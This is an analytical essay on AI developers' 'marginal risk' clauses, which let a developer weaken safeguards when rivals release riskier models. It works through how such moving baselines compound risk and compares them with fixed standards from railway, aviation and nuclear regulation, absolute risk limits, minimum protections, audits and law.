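The two can also occur together. The Frontier Model Forum worries that irresponsible developers could release risky models without regard for the wider effects, "shifting baselines for all actors". Careful developers could then add their small increases to the higher baseline. In the 5% example, a single reckless release at twice the starting risk would raise the baseline as much as about 14 permitted releases, and the next developer could lawfully release a model with 2.1 times the starting risk.

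### Counting models that rivals have not yet released

So far the baseline has included only existing models. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung warn that companies could make one another reckless by also counting the models they expect from competitors.

Suppose two companies follow the 5% rule, and the riskiest current model is at 100 on a risk scale. If they count only existing models, neither can go above 105 with its next release. But if each expects the other to release a model at 130 soon and already counts it, each may release a model at 136.5, 5% above that. Both do so, and each concludes that its forecast was too low. If both had expected 110, they would have stopped at 115.5.

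When each company expects the other to be reckless, that expectation largely brings about the result it predicts, and total risk rises as much in one round as it otherwise would over seven releases. Neither company would learn from the outcome that it had been wrong to expect recklessness, because its competitor did release a riskier model. Neither would know that the other had also acted on a forecast of its competitor's behavior.

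A company cannot sensibly ignore the future altogether. If a rival has announced that it will publish a model's weights next week, a decision that ignores this will soon be out of date. But a dated public commitment is much better evidence than a general belief that competitors are careless. Under OpenAI's clause, neither is grounds for an adjustment.

### How much one more developer adds

Adding up repeated steps doesn't show how much of the total risk any one developer is responsible for, and *marginal risk is bs* prompted a dispute about this. Its author argued that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total chance of human extinction were 10%, for instance, one developer's share would be about 1% to 3%. The author doubted that a reduction of this size could make an unacceptable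 risk acceptable.

A commenter replied with a counterexample in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first developer to build one determines what happens to the world. There is a 10% chance that its AI is safe enough and also prevents more dangerous ones from following, and a 90% chance that everyone dies.

With two developers, the chance that at least one builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and 90% of that is 86.4%. With three, it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. The commenter's figures are correct, and a row for a single developer makes the pattern clearer:

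| Developers | At least one builds it | Catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds about one thirty-first of the total, far less than the third that the author's rule of thumb would give.

This result depends mostly on the 80% figure. With two developers, the dangerous AI is already almost certain to be built, so a third developer can add little risk. If each had only a 1% chance of building it, the total risk with three developers would be about 2.7%, and the third would add about 0.9 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. The assumption that the first developer decides everything matters less. If any unsafe AI would cause the catastrophe, the third developer would add 5.6 points in the 80% case, which is still a small part of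 the total.

The author conceded that the estimate had been too naive and observed that it is more accurate when the risk is smaller. A footnote later added to the post gives two reasons why it was too high. First, if two AIs would each have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. Second, developers use similar technology, so one developer's failure makes another's more likely. The footnote adds that having more developers might increase competition and risk-taking, which would raise the estimate.

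So the commenter was right about the arithmetic, at least for very high risks. But the example also shows that a small marginal risk isn't necessarily reassuring. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points, and together these add up to 8.64 points. No developer's marginal risk includes the remaining 80 or so points of the total, although the risk would be zero if all three stopped. (Meta's old test had the same gap when either of two models was enough for an attack.) And 2.88 points is small only by comparison, since it amounts to about 230 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

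The commenter accepted that a calculation like this leaves out the possibility that developers coordinate and the greater chance that someone defects when there are more of them. The author saw hope in the very high risks, because a developer that faced a large chance of killing everyone, itself included, would not want to go ahead even for its own sake. The author compared this to a stag hunt, a game in which each party prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do. If the author is right, an agreement to hold back would be easiest to keep when each developer's marginal risk looks smallest, provided the developers believe the risk is that high.

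The example also assumes that all three developers are equally likely to make their AI safe. If the third had a 50% chance of doing so and the others still had 10%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 86.4% to about 76%, because the careful developer might finish first. Another commenter on the post made roughly this point, that people who work on advanced AI believe they are improving the odds. The author replied that the post was about marginal risk as an accepted way to justify dangerous decisions, whatever people's motives might be. Anthropic makes a related argument against pausing unilaterally.

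The post's moral objection does not depend on these numbers. The author imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally insecure laboratory would not make this acceptable. In this example the risks do add up almost fully, since one laboratory would have an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two would have a 21% chance of starting at least one.

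### Rules that slow the increase

OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it cites. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly promised "more conservative safeguards than the other AI developer". Such promises slow a decline in safeguards, because companies that keep them cannot take turns adopting weaker safeguards than each other. But a company can still weaken its safeguards a lot in response to a careless rival, as long as they stay more protective than the rival's.

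The promise also covers only safeguards, while the models keep improving. If a company still blocks 90% of harmful requests but each successful request becomes twice as useful to an attacker, the risk that gets through doubles. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk does not require it to add up earlier adjustments. Ten adjustments that each raised the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

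The Frontier Model Forum suggests another approach, in which developers commit to standards as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. Its effect depends on how the baseline is defined. If it means the strictest developer's safeguards, standards could not fall unless that developer lowered its own. If it means the average, one careless company can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose four companies block 90% of harmful requests and a fifth blocks 20%. The average is 76%. If the four drop to 76%, the new average is about 65%, and if they drop to that, the next is about 56%. After ten rounds, the four would block less than 30% of harmful requests, although none of them had gone below the average.

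An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum in June 2025, allowed lower security for a model resembling widely available ones "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". A rival's model could therefore no longer have justified lower security once it had clearly contributed to severe risks. That might have interrupted a long series of small steps, but probably only after something had gone wrong. The September 2025 version dropped this condition.

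A fixed standard would prevent the slow increase most directly, as long as developers kept to it. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that they could without industry-wide or international standards, and Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause supports that doubt. Suppose one company in the 5% example stops at 1.5 times the starting level while its competitors continue to 2.3 times. It will be under strong pressure to give up the limit, and if it does, the limit will only have delayed its contribution to the risk.

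The Forum also objects that a fixed standard does not account for changes in the world, some of which have nothing to do with AI. This is a good reason to revise a standard occasionally, such as when vaccines or software defences improve. It is a weaker reason to let the standard change with every release, because a competitor's carelessness does not make a dangerous model safer.

A fixed standard is useful even if a company later abandons it, because the company has to change its published policy to do so, and outsiders can see the change and ask for reasons. When Anthropic dropped its promise, GovAI and others could compare the old text with the new one and object. A company that relies on a moving baseline could accept the same increase in risk over 17 releases without changing its policy.

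## What can be used instead of a rival's model, and what has been validated

European transport regulators also use a moving baseline, but their rules move it towards greater safety. Under GAMAB, a new railway system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. A similar rule would have stopped the first release in the 5% example because it allows no additional risk.

### How the railway baseline improves

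France applies a nearly identical principle, GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), to metros, trams and secondary railways. STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to satisfy it in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

A builder must first obey any mandatory technical rules. Beyond those, it can show that a system is safe by following recognised good practice, by comparing the system with an existing one, or by analysing the risks explicitly. The comparison is meant for cases that no recognised good practice covers, and the existing system has to meet several conditions:

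- It has run for at least two years, and no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect.
- It does a comparable job in comparable conditions, so a builder compares a metro with a metro and a tram with a tram.
- The builder understands it thoroughly and can list every difference between it and the new system.
- The state's inspectors accept it as a reference.

The builder must also find out where good practice has advanced since the older system was designed, then either meet the newer standard or justify the gap. STRMTG prefers references that entered service recently. These rules tend to improve the baseline. A careless operator can't lower it, because a system with a bad record does not qualify as a reference, and STRMTG states that matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough to get permission to operate. By contrast, a developer can use a competitor clause only if the rival's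 model is poorly protected.

STRMTG also does not let tram builders count the car accidents a new line would prevent by getting some people to switch to trams. Trams are generally safer than cars, so a builder could otherwise claim that even a rather dangerous tram would reduce accidents overall. STRMTG excludes this effect because counting it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. This means that if a tram would kill two people a year but prevent five deaths on the road, France might still reject it for being less safe than other trams. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not defend weak safeguards by saying that its users would otherwise use a more careless company's model.

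The principle would be hard to apply to frontier AI. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 could cite only models from before late 2024, and AI changes a lot in two years. A model that can do something no earlier model could would have no reference. In France, a builder with a wholly new design has to analyse the risks explicitly. GAME also applies to each system separately, so it would allow ten new tram lines that are each as safe as the old ones, even though the total number of accidents would rise.

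Military engineers have a better reason to consider what happens if they hold a system back. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, says they must compare deploying such a system with not deploying it, because the system changes the risk from external threats. Mishaps remain subject to ordinary safety management. For example, an air-defence battery might be worth having because it stops enemy missiles, but this would not excuse a faulty trigger. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier resembles the argument about external threats. The point about mishaps suggests that even if Anthropic's case is sound, it does not justify weaker protection against accidents. The paper also leaves the final decision to an authority, not the manufacturer.

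### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators in some industries set limits that do not refer to other companies. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most one failure per billion flight-hours that prevents a safe landing. Airlines that together flew 50 million hours a year would therefore expect at most one such failure every 20 years.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Railway companies often use a similar band between acceptable and unacceptable risk, according to *Is it safe enough?*, a conference paper by the rail safety specialist van Veen (2014). A company has to consider further reducing a risk that falls in this band, but it usually doesn't have to do so if the cost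 outweighs the gain in safety.

A plant's risk limit does not rise when another plant has an accident. AI developers could also use such limits if they could estimate risk well enough to tell whether their models met them.

Testing alone cannot establish such low rates. If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand trials show only that the rate is below 0.3%, and reaching one in a billion would take three billion trials. Engineers instead estimate such rates by combining the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft is lost only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the combined rate is one in a billion.

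This doesn't work well for AI models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers often have historical failure rates for components, while AI developers rely more on qualitative judgement and expert estimates. A developer might have three safeguards that each stop 999 attacks in 1,000, but an attacker looks for the one request that gets past all three, so the safeguards' failures are not independent. It also isn't obvious which unit of use to measure risk against. Aircraft risk can be measured per flight hour, but a developer could measure an AI model's risk per conversation, per user or per year, and nobody knows how many people are running a copy of an open-weight model.

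Van Veen warns that even in rail, estimates for something totally new would rest mostly on educated guesses, because people can identify only the risks they can imagine. He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile because it makes engineers think about safety.

### Five rules applied to the same model

The invented example in the first section shows how the alternatives differ. Attackers succeed 15% of the time with the developer's new model when its full safeguards are on, and 52% when they are off. They succeed 50% of the time with a rival's model and 20% with the models of 2023. Suppose the developer wants to weaken its safeguards.

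| Rule | Result with safeguards off | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Add no more than 5 points to the rival's model | Adds 2 points | Remove the safeguards |
| Add no more than 5 points to the models of 2023 | Adds 32 points | Weaken them until attackers succeed 25% of the time |
| Keep attackers' success below an absolute limit of 20% | 32 points above the limit | Weaken them until attackers succeed just under 20% of the time |
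| Apply full safeguards to any model that reaches 40% without them | Over the threshold | Nothing |
| Compare with the rival, but never let attackers succeed more than 30% of the time | Adds 2 points but breaks the minimum | Weaken them until attackers succeed 30% of the time |

The limits are arbitrary, and stricter or looser ones would change the last column. (A real absolute limit would also have to cover how many people attempt an attack and how much harm each success does.) But the rival's 50% doesn't affect the outcome in the second, third and fourth rows, and in the fifth it can lower protection only to a certain point.

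### A fixed baseline

Anthropic's 2023 baseline for new weapons and OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology are fixed, but each company has combined its baseline with an exception for when rivals are careless. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic in 2025 used the 2023 baseline to measure a model's risk before safeguards, while the exception applied to the safeguards. OpenAI's policy still has this structure. A fixed baseline therefore replaces comparison with rivals only if the developer also uses it to judge the risk that remains after safeguards.

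A baseline fixed at 2023 gets harder to measure over time. This weakness is less obvious than the usual objection, which is that a company cannot keep to an old standard while its competitors move on. To measure how much a model adds to the tools of 2023, researchers need a comparison group that has only those tools. By 2026, search engines were giving AI-written answers, many volunteers had used chatbots for years, and companies had withdrawn many of their older models. If the comparison group succeeded 26% of the time instead of 20% because of what its members had learned from newer AI, the measured uplift of a model whose users succeeded 52% of the time would fall from 32 points to 26, even though the policy's baseline year had not changed.

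Researchers could avoid this by reusing results from groups tested in 2023, but only for tasks those groups did. For a new task, they would have to estimate how people in 2023 would have done.

### An absolute limit on risk

A developer with an absolute risk limit would estimate how likely its model is to cause a given amount of harm and go ahead only if that probability was low enough. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that high-stakes industries often require positive evidence that risks are below such a limit. Such a requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to wait if it could not estimate the risk.

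No leading developer is close to having a checkable limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 by the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would tolerate. The frameworks typically used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Google did promise in 2018 not to build AI applications likely to cause overall harm, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* regards as a very vague limit.

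The main weakness is the quality of the estimates. Suppose a regulator wants the chance of a successful biological attack with a model's help to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. If one person a year seriously attempts an attack, the model may give that person at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If ten people try, the limit for each is 1 in 100,000, and if a hundred try, it is 1 in a million. Nobody knows which of these limits is right. To be confident that the model met even the 1 in 100,000 limit, researchers would have to watch about 300,000 attempts fail.

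A developer also has an incentive to produce low estimates, and whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and how to handle uncertainty. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommended that companies use risk limits indirectly. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a dangerous ability could lead to harm and work out at what level of ability the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would base its decisions mainly on it. American nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way to decide which safety measures are adequate.

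Even when the risk estimates are poor, a company that has written down a limit beforehand will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. Koessler and her co-authors think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits, but in 2024 they encouraged companies to start experimenting with them.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues try to improve the estimates by adapting a method from other high-risk industries. They object that current assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, and that assessors seldom seriously try to cover the ways AI could harm society. A more complete list of those ways would help, but someone would still have to estimate how likely each one is.

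A limit on each model's risk doesn't limit total risk, either. If five developers each stay just below 1 in 10,000 a year, the total could be nearly 5 in 10,000. To cap the total, someone would have to divide the allowed risk among the developers and decide what to do when a sixth arrived.

### Safeguards that do not depend on rivals

The simplest alternative is to keep the "if-then" structure that most frameworks have and drop the exception. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it promised, regardless of what other developers do. OpenAI's 2023 framework worked this way. Meta's 2026 framework does in part, using numerical thresholds that do not depend on competitors.

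Such a rule spares a developer from having to judge a rival's model, but the developer will sometimes pay for protection that achieves little, such as the two points in the table. This drawback is greater when the safeguards are expensive.

The rule also depends on the threshold being set at the right level. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers use a model's abilities as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside circumstances, such as who might attack and how. It is then harder to say how strong the safeguards should be, because they are no longer tied to a concrete way harm could happen. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that it was unclear whether companies' capability thresholds kept risk at an acceptable level.

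Another weakness, SaferAI's reviewers found, is that companies often commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them beforehand. The companies were more precise about security than about preventing misuse. By the reviewers' scoring, an imaginary company that copied the best provision from every framework would get 74% for protection against theft and 40% for measures such as refusals and monitoring. A company that has promised only to develop suitable safeguards can end up with weak ones without invoking an exception.

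Companies can also loosen their commitments without relying on a competitor clause. In February 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, and it had changed "would" to "may" in several other places. The reviewers found no clear justification for the changes. They also caution that a company's public commitments may not match what it does internally.

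### A minimum level of protection

A developer could still compare its model with rivals' models but set minimum protections that it keeps whatever the comparison shows. Anthropic's lasting protections against known chemical and biological weapons come close to this. The French railway rules also set a minimum, because a builder cannot use a comparison to avoid the mandatory technical rules.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival sets a limit that falls when the rival's safeguards weaken, unlike a fixed minimum. In the earlier example, OpenAI could go from refusing 90% of dangerous requests to refusing 25% and still keep the promise. With a fixed minimum of 70%, the share of dangerous requests that got through could rise from 10% to only 30%, instead of 75%.

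A minimum is easier to defend commercially than a full set of unconditional safeguards, because the company keeps some freedom to respond to competitors. A minimum also requires less evidence about rivals, since a mistaken judgement can do only limited damage. But a company may start treating the minimum as its target. If it did so in the 70% example, three times as many dangerous requests would get through as before.

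The minimum refusal rate would have to rise as models improve. If each successful request became twice as useful to an attacker, a 70% minimum would have to become 85% to give the same protection. The minimum would be meaningful only if companies measured refusals in the same way. Refusals are also only one safeguard, and a minimum for monitoring would be much harder to write as a number.

### Outside review and law

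A company can break any of these rules unnoticed if nobody checks. Outside reviewers could do the checking, and they could also confirm a claim about a rival, because the rival might show them safeguards it would never show a competitor. In France, an approved independent body evaluates the safety case for any project that needs authorisation, and state inspectors must approve the comparison.

AI companies rarely promise anything comparable. The strongest commitment SaferAI's reviewers found was from G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which promised annual outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a review roughly once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. None of the twelve companies reviewed committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

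Compliance reviews are useful but narrow. An auditor whose only job was to check that OpenAI had followed its competitor clause could establish whether it had made a public acknowledgement and had evidence about the rival, but would have no reason to question whether the clause is a good idea. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025*, the centre's researchers have developed frameworks for such reviews.

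Only law can bind rivals that do not want to cooperate. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law holds a company to its own framework, so a company that correctly followed its competitor clause would presumably not be breaking that framework. Such a law makes promises more reliable but not stricter, and it may even discourage companies from making strict ones.

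The EU goes further by requiring developers to show that a model's risks are acceptable, although those who sign its code write their own criteria. A stronger law would set the limit or the minimum itself and apply it to every developer selling in that market. Careful companies would then no longer be at a disadvantage there, which would address the main practical objection to fixed standards. Such a law might still not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights, which people everywhere could download.

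### What reviewers have concluded about the practice

Williams and colleagues, who examined the comparison with rivals most closely, concluded in October 2025 that it "should not be accepted as a best practice" without significant analysis and public discussion. They call marginal risk in general a sensible approach, but they consider the comparison with rivals underdeveloped in companies' frameworks and underexplored in academic research. Their brief did not go through formal peer review, and they left possible remedies for industry and governments to later briefs in the series.

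A few months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum had taken the more neutral position that the choice of baseline is an open question. It did not endorse the comparison with rivals' models as sound. An industry body whose own members disagree in practice could hardly be expected to go much further.

SaferAI's reviewers were more critical, citing the concern that companies could weaken their standards collectively. They reduced Google DeepMind's score for defining acceptable risk when the company introduced a comparison with competitors into its decisions about releasing models. But they accepted the Forum's point that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage, and suggested that companies may need some way to coordinate.

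In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues listed as an open problem how to measure risk so that results remain comparable and reveal increases across the whole industry. They warned that comparing models with competitors' could create a false sense of safety. They classified the problem as a failure to put existing knowledge into practice. That seems too optimistic, because developers, the Forum and independent researchers disagree about which baseline to use, so companies have no settled method to put into practice. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately proposed no solution, but said that developers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations should find one.

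### What validation would require

A developer that relies on a rival's model needs evidence that it can judge such models correctly. Companies could test this by assessing one another's models from outside, recording their conclusions, then comparing them with what the owners know. To show that it wrongly finds a rival's safeguards weaker in less than 10% of cases, a developer would need to judge at least 29 independent cases without a mistake to be reasonably confident. If its real error rate were 10%, it would have just under a 5% chance of getting all 29 right (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). Finding that many independent cases would be difficult, because there are only a few frontier developers and most of their models share safeguards with earlier ones.

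Researchers could also test the rules on past releases. They would run the same tests of dangerous abilities on a series of successive models and work out which releases each rule would have stopped. If the moving baseline let through a series that a fixed one would have interrupted, they would see how large the gap between the two baselines became and how quickly. They could do much of this with open-weight models, which remain available after newer ones replace them. The results would replace an invented 5% with real figures, although they would measure abilities rather than harm.

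The claim that weaker safeguards leave total risk unchanged is harder to test, because it depends on what attackers do after a model refuses to help them. Catastrophes are too rare to test it on, but researchers could predict whether common crimes such as fraud will rise when a company relaxes a safeguard, and then check. Accurate predictions about such crimes would be only weak evidence about biological weapons, because the people involved and the skills they need are so different.

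Very little of this work exists. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has proposed methods for evaluating safeguards. Either could become part of a validation study, but neither shows that a company can relax its safeguards without raising total risk. OpenAI did not announce that it had used its clause for Astra, so outsiders had no adjustment to study in that release.

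None of the alternatives has been validated for frontier AI either. Uplift studies can measure how much a model adds to a fixed baseline, but they don't show that adding little is safe enough. Aviation's limit is based on decades of data about aircraft, and nobody has comparable data about AI models. Audits could show whether a company keeps its promises, but not whether those promises are adequate. Ziosi and colleagues add that even the standard techniques for deciding whether to release, delay or restrict a product remain largely untested on frontier AI.
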